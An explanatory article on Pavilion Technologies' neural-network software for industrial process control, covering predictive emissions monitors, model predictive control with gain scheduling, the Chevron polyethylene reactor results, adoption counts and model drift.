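Pavilion had also moved beyond oil and chemicals into pharmaceuticals, food and drink, plastics and paper. Tinham reported that it was setting up in Britain and offering customers a guaranteed return. Its marketing director, Amy George, put the usual value at $100,000 to $1 million in energy, raw materials and quality, and said that dissatisfied customers could return the equipment. Walt Boyes (2006), in *Pavilion keeps on going*, described stricter terms for the offer, called ValueFirst, under which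 customers did not pay if the system missed targets agreed in advance. The offer suggests that Pavilion was confident in its software, but does not show how often the software met those targets.

When Boyes visited in November 2006, Pavilion had just released the second version of Pavilion8, a web-based suite that included tools for managing process and environmental data. By then the company was best known for model predictive control, which uses a model to plan future moves within limits, carries out the first move and then plans again. Pavilion also had an alliance with the oil services company Halliburton.

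Rockwell Automation, a large American maker of factory control equipment, bought Pavilion in October 2007. According to the ownership record of Skeirik's patent, the business became Rockwell Automation Pavilion that November and merged into Rockwell Automation in January 2008. Rockwell continued to patent related inventions, including a way to check laboratory results against a model's predictions. It received another patent on model predictive control in 2017. It is unclear how widely factories use Pavilion8 in 2025 and 2026, or how much of the original neural network software it still contains.

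## How did Pavilion's neural networks run a factory, and how well?

Pavilion's controllers were most useful in plants that make several products on the same equipment. A polyethylene reactor, for example, may switch every few days between grades of plastic with different melt indexes (a measure of how easily the plastic flows when molten). The gain (how much an output changes for a given change in an input once the process has settled) can differ tenfold between grades.

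Most controllers that planned ahead used a linear model, which has a single fixed gain. Suppose the true gain is 1 at one grade and 10 at another, and the output has to rise by 5. If the model's gain is 1, the controller raises the input by 5, which raises the output by 50 at the more sensitive grade. If the model's gain is 10, the controller raises the input by 0.5, which raises the output by only 0.5 at the less sensitive grade.

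Pavilion used neural networks to estimate a product's properties and to predict how the plant would respond to changes, as Pavilion's Stephen Piche outlined in a 1999 talk, *Model Predictive Control using Neural Networks*.

### Estimating pollution with soft sensors

Pavilion's best-documented soft sensors estimated air pollution from measurements that a plant was already taking. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required continuous monitoring of gases such as nitrogen oxides. *Implementation of a Software CEM™ for NOx Emissions Monitoring* (Havener and Terhune, 1993) reports that monitoring instruments typically cost $150,000 to $300,000 and needed frequent recalibration. Havener worked for Pavilion and Terhune for Eastman Chemical, one of the companies that Pavilion credited with its founding. Together the two companies developed a software replacement for these instruments on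 a gas-fired boiler at Eastman's plant in Batesville, Arkansas.

For five days, portable instruments measured the boiler's emissions while it ran at a wide range of rates. Pavilion's Process Insights program then trained a neural network to predict the emissions from the boiler's ordinary sensors. The network estimated emissions from the live readings, so the plant no longer needed an instrument in the chimney.

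A broken sensor could spoil the emissions estimate, so the software also included a model that checked each sensor against the others. If one reading stopped fitting the rest, the software raised an alarm and replaced the reading with an estimated value. At Batesville, five of the 21 sensors could fail at once before the emissions estimate became less accurate than the rules required.

An outside company tested the system against reference measurements in June 1993, and the plant received its operating permit in July. Because of tests like this, the emissions monitors are better supported by evidence than most of Pavilion's other products. *Predictive Emissions Monitoring System (PEMS) for a Paper Mill Power Boiler* (1997) reports that a similar neural network monitor at a Temple-Inland paper mill in Texas passed three repeat accuracy audits after its installation in October 1995.

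Another paper mill, in Cottonton, Alabama, had used Pavilion's monitor since 1997 and asked the federal Environmental Protection Agency to accept it under stricter rules. EPA (2003) approved it with conditions. *Consolidated Compliance Requirements for the NOx Predictive Emission Monitoring System* (2015) lists extra quality checks that the agency required at the mill because of the results of its later field studies of predictive monitors and portable analysers. A Pavilion press release, Pollution Online's *EPA Approves Pavilion's Software CEM® Under NOx SIP Call Rules* (2003), reported more than 200 installations since 1993. In 2009 the agency issued a general standard for such monitors, *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems*.

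Du, an engineer at the University of Calgary, objects that neural network monitors are "black boxes". Accuracy audits partly address this by comparing the monitors' estimates with real measurements, but they do not show how the network arrives at an estimate.

### How model predictive control plans ahead

A soft sensor only produces an estimate, and something still has to decide what to change. Pavilion's controller, Process Perfecter, used model predictive control (MPC). At regular intervals, usually of some minutes, the software predicts the plant's outputs over a period longer than the plant takes to settle. It then searches for the series of input changes with the lowest total cost. Piche, Keeler and colleagues (1999), in *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, give a simple version of this cost, called the objective function:

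J = sum over future steps of [ (predicted output − set point)² + (change in input)² ]

The squared change in input discourages violent adjustments. Pavilion's own objective function had thirteen terms.

Suppose raising the input by 1 immediately raises the output by 2, the output is 10 below its set point, and the controller looks only one step ahead. The controller chooses the input change u that minimizes (10 − 2u)² + u², the sum of the squared error and the squared change. A change of 5 would remove the error, but the sum would be 25. A change of 4 leaves an error of 2 and gives the minimum sum, 4 + 16 = 20.

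The search must also stay within limits on each input and on how fast it can change. If the largest change allowed in one step is 3, the controller raises the input by 3 and the output rises by 6. A real controller plans many steps ahead but carries out only the first, by sending new set points to the plant's ordinary controllers. It then takes new measurements and plans again. In the example, the remaining error is 4, so the next change is 1.6.

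The controller also uses new measurements to correct the model's predictions. If the model predicted an output of 100 and the plant produced 103, the controller adds 3 to later predictions.

According to *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003), the benefit of better control comes mainly from running the plant closer to a limit, such as a maximum level of impurity, rather than from the reduced variation itself. A plant whose output varies less can run closer to a limit without crossing it, and the best operating point is often at a limit.

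### Combining a neural network with a linear model

Engineers usually build a model for MPC by running plant tests, in which they change one input at a time and record the response. According to Qin and Badgwell, a test can take up to 15 days, with engineers watching the plant around the clock. Repeating the test at every grade would be impractical, but most plants already had several years of stored data covering all their grades.

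Piche and colleagues used both kinds of data. They trained a neural network on the historical data, using variants of backpropagation, to predict the settled output for each combination of inputs. The network has no information about how long the plant takes to settle. For this they fitted a linear model to plant tests at a single grade:

y_t = −a₁y_(t−1) − a₂y_(t−2) + b₁u_(t−d−1) + b₂u_(t−d−2)

Here y is the output, u is the input and d is a delay. The model is called second-order because it goes back two steps. Its gain is (b₁ + b₂)/(1 + a₁ + a₂), so multiplying both b values by the same number changes the gain without changing the timing. For example, if the linear model has a gain of 2 and the network's curve has a slope of 1 at the current operating point, the software halves both b values.

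This adjustment, called gain scheduling, works for small changes but fails for large ones because it doesn't account for how the gain will change along the way. Suppose the input has to rise from 0 to 1, and the slope of the network's curve rises steadily from 1 to 10 over that range. The average slope is 5.5, so the output rises by 5.5. Using the starting gain of 1, the controller would calculate that the input has to rise by 5.5 to produce this change, which is 5.5 times the increase needed.

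Piche and colleagues therefore used "two-point gain scheduling". When the set point changes, the software uses the network to find the input the plant will need once it settles. It then calculates the network's slope at the starting and final inputs, and moves the gain gradually from the first slope to the second during the change. This takes much less computing than running the whole network at every step of the search.

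The published equations do not quite do this. Once the plant has settled, they reduce to

change in output = g_i × Δu + (g_f − g_i) × Δu² / (u_f − u_i)

where g_i and g_f are the starting and final gains, u_i and u_f are the starting and final inputs, and Δu is the change in input so far. With gains of 1 and 10 and a full change of 1, the output rises by 1 + 9 = 10 instead of 5.5. The ratio of output change to input change reaches 10, as intended, but Piche and colleagues define the gain as a slope, and the slope reaches 19. On the way back from 1 to 0, the final slope is −8, so the model predicts that the last part of the change will push the output in the wrong direction. Halving the squared term would correct both results.

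Qin and Badgwell give equivalent equations for Process Perfecter, so the error is probably not a misprint in one paper. It is unclear whether the software used the equations in this form. If it did, frequent replanning would have limited the effect of the error, because the starting and final gains become more similar as the plant approaches its target. The final input also comes directly from the network, so the error affects the plant's path more than where it ends up.

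Qin and Badgwell point out another limitation of the design, which is that only the gain changes between grades, while the timing stays the same. The model therefore cannot represent a reactor that takes one hour to respond at one grade and three hours at another.

### Limits on the gains

Engineers could also set upper and lower limits on the starting and final gains. When the two limits were equal, the controller behaved like the linear controllers they already knew, and they could widen the limits as they came to trust it. Piche and colleagues reported that this flexibility was important in getting many plants to accept the controller.

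Eric Hartman, Keeler's colleague at MCC, published a method in 2000 for building such limits into the network during training. According to a patent on the same technique, *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints*, training reduces both the usual error on the data and a penalty that applies wherever the network's gain is outside a range chosen by the user. If the range is 1 to 12, a gain of 8 adds no penalty, but a gain of 15 does, so training pushes it down even if the network then fits the data slightly less well. Because training balances the penalty against the error, the gain stays within the range at most points, but not necessarily at all of them.

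The limits on gain matter most outside the range of the training data. Qin and Badgwell explain that units with an S-shaped response flatten out there, so the network's gain falls towards zero. Without a minimum gain, a controller would calculate that it needed an enormous change in the input to have any effect.

Suppose the gain limits are 1 and 3, and the input goes 2 units beyond the data. The predicted change in output must then be between 2 and 6. If the plant's true gain is also within the limits, the predicted change is wrong by at most 4. Piche and colleagues said that limits could "guarantee" performance outside the data, but this depends on the engineer choosing the right limits. Aspen Technology, a competitor, instead calculated how much to trust its network and gradually switched to a linear model when confidence was low.

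### The Chevron reactor

The most detailed published result comes from a polyethylene reactor at Chevron Chemical's plant in Cedar Bayou, Texas, which made about 230,000 tons of plastic a year. The controller had to manage seven inputs and five outputs, and some gains varied by a factor of ten or more. Each change of grade had taken several hours, during which the reactor made lower-quality plastic. Linear and gain-scheduled controllers had achieved limited success on similar reactors.

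Pavilion trained the network on two years of historical data covering every grade. It ran no plant tests there, and took the timing from that data and from engineers' knowledge of the process. After two years of operation, Piche and colleagues reported that the variance of the melt index and the average time for a grade change had both halved. Unscheduled shutdowns had stopped, and operators had accepted the controller.

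Halving the variance reduces the typical deviation from the target by about 29 percent. The shorter grade changes may have been worth more. The reactor made about 26 tons an hour on average, so cutting a four-hour change to two hours would avoid about 50 tons of lower-quality plastic each time.

These are large improvements, but a before-and-after comparison of one reactor cannot show how much the neural network contributed. A linear MPC system might have achieved some of the same gains by coordinating all seven inputs. New instruments, a different mix of grades or closer attention from engineers during the project could also have helped. Running a linear controller on the same reactor part of the time would have separated these effects, but Piche and his co-authors reported no such test. The original results came from a 1998 conference paper, and at least two of its three authors worked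 for Pavilion.

Chevron does seem to have been satisfied. It later signed a three-year, $2.17 million contract for Pavilion's emissions monitors at Cedar Bayou. In Chemical Online's *Chevron Chemical Opts for Simulated Emissions Monitoring at Cedar Bayou*, senior project engineer Mike Maggio cited Process Perfecter's performance as one reason he expected the monitors to work.

*Nonlinear model predictive control using neural networks* (Piché, Sayyar-Rodsari and colleagues, 2000) again uses a polyethylene reactor as its industrial example and adds a simulated stirred tank. Other plants used the controller for pulp, milk drying and oil refining, but detailed results from them are harder to find.

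### How many plants used it?

Piche and colleagues claimed more than 50 industrial applications and said a recent survey had found that their nonlinear controller was the most widely used in the process industries. The survey they cited, by Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell, covers linear model predictive control. They probably meant *An Overview of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Applications*, which Qin and Badgwell presented in 1998.

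Qin and Badgwell's later survey broadly supports the claim. Qin and Badgwell began collecting figures from suppliers in mid-1999, and Pavilion reported 43 of the 93 nonlinear applications. Continental Controls was next with 36, and no other supplier had more than six. Pavilion's total included 15 applications in polymers, 13 in refining and nine in food processing. The difference between 43 and "over 50" may come from different ways of counting. Each supplier decided what counted as an application, and the survey left out systems that customers had built under licence.

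Pavilion therefore led a very small field. Suppliers reported 4,542 linear applications in the same survey, so nonlinear controllers of all kinds made up about 2 percent of the total, and Pavilion's made up less than 1 percent. Qin and Badgwell warned against treating these counts as market shares, because one application might control a single variable and another several hundred. In *Industrial Model Predictive Control* (2002), Badgwell and Qin concluded that companies had used nonlinear MPC on small problems where linear MPC had done poorly, such as making polymers.

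### Misleading data and changing plants

Many control engineers ignored historical data because plants record it while controllers and operators are already correcting the process. Suppose operators open a cooling valve whenever a reactor gets too hot. In the data, high cooling flow goes with high temperature, so a network could learn that cooling water heats the reactor. A controller using this network would reduce the cooling when the reactor was hot.

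Pavilion had reasonable answers to this. Data from many grades includes periods when operators deliberately moved the plant to new conditions, which gives the network better evidence of cause and effect. Engineers can also set gain limits to rule out a response in the wrong direction, if they know the right one. Timing is harder to recover from historical data, so the standard method used plant tests. Because the Chevron project did without these tests, it relied more on the engineers' knowledge.

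A model can also become outdated. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, note that historical data may no longer match a plant after equipment ages, deposits build up or engineers modify the process. Collecting new data can mean stopping production. They also consider safety requirements a major obstacle, and argue that operators will not trust machine learning without some guarantee of safe behaviour. Limits on the inputs prevent extreme adjustments but do not guarantee that the product or process stays within safe bounds.

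MPC can cope with some of this drift because it keeps correcting its predictions. If deposits halve the true gain, each adjustment closes only half the gap, and the controller closes more of it next time. But if the true gain grows to more than twice the model's, a controller set to close the whole gap at once will overshoot by more than the original error, and its next correction will overshoot by even more. The software therefore needs a new model before the gains change too much. Qin and Badgwell found that suppliers lacked methods for checking whether a model had seriously deteriorated after the controller went into service.

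Researchers were still working on this problem in 2025, when a team from the University of Texas and ExxonMobil published a way to update a neural network while it is in use (Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues, *Staying Alive*). Their method finds the weights that contribute most to the current error and changes only those. In four case studies, it was at least as accurate as continuing to train the network in the usual way, and each update took much less time. The method is meant for gradual changes that leave the basic structure of the process intact, and the case studies tested predictions, not control of a working plant.

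Linear models are still the norm in industrial model predictive control, and there seems to be no public count of neural network controllers in factories for 2025 or 2026. According to Hammond and colleagues, engineers still usually train a network on past data before using it, and revise it when its performance drops.
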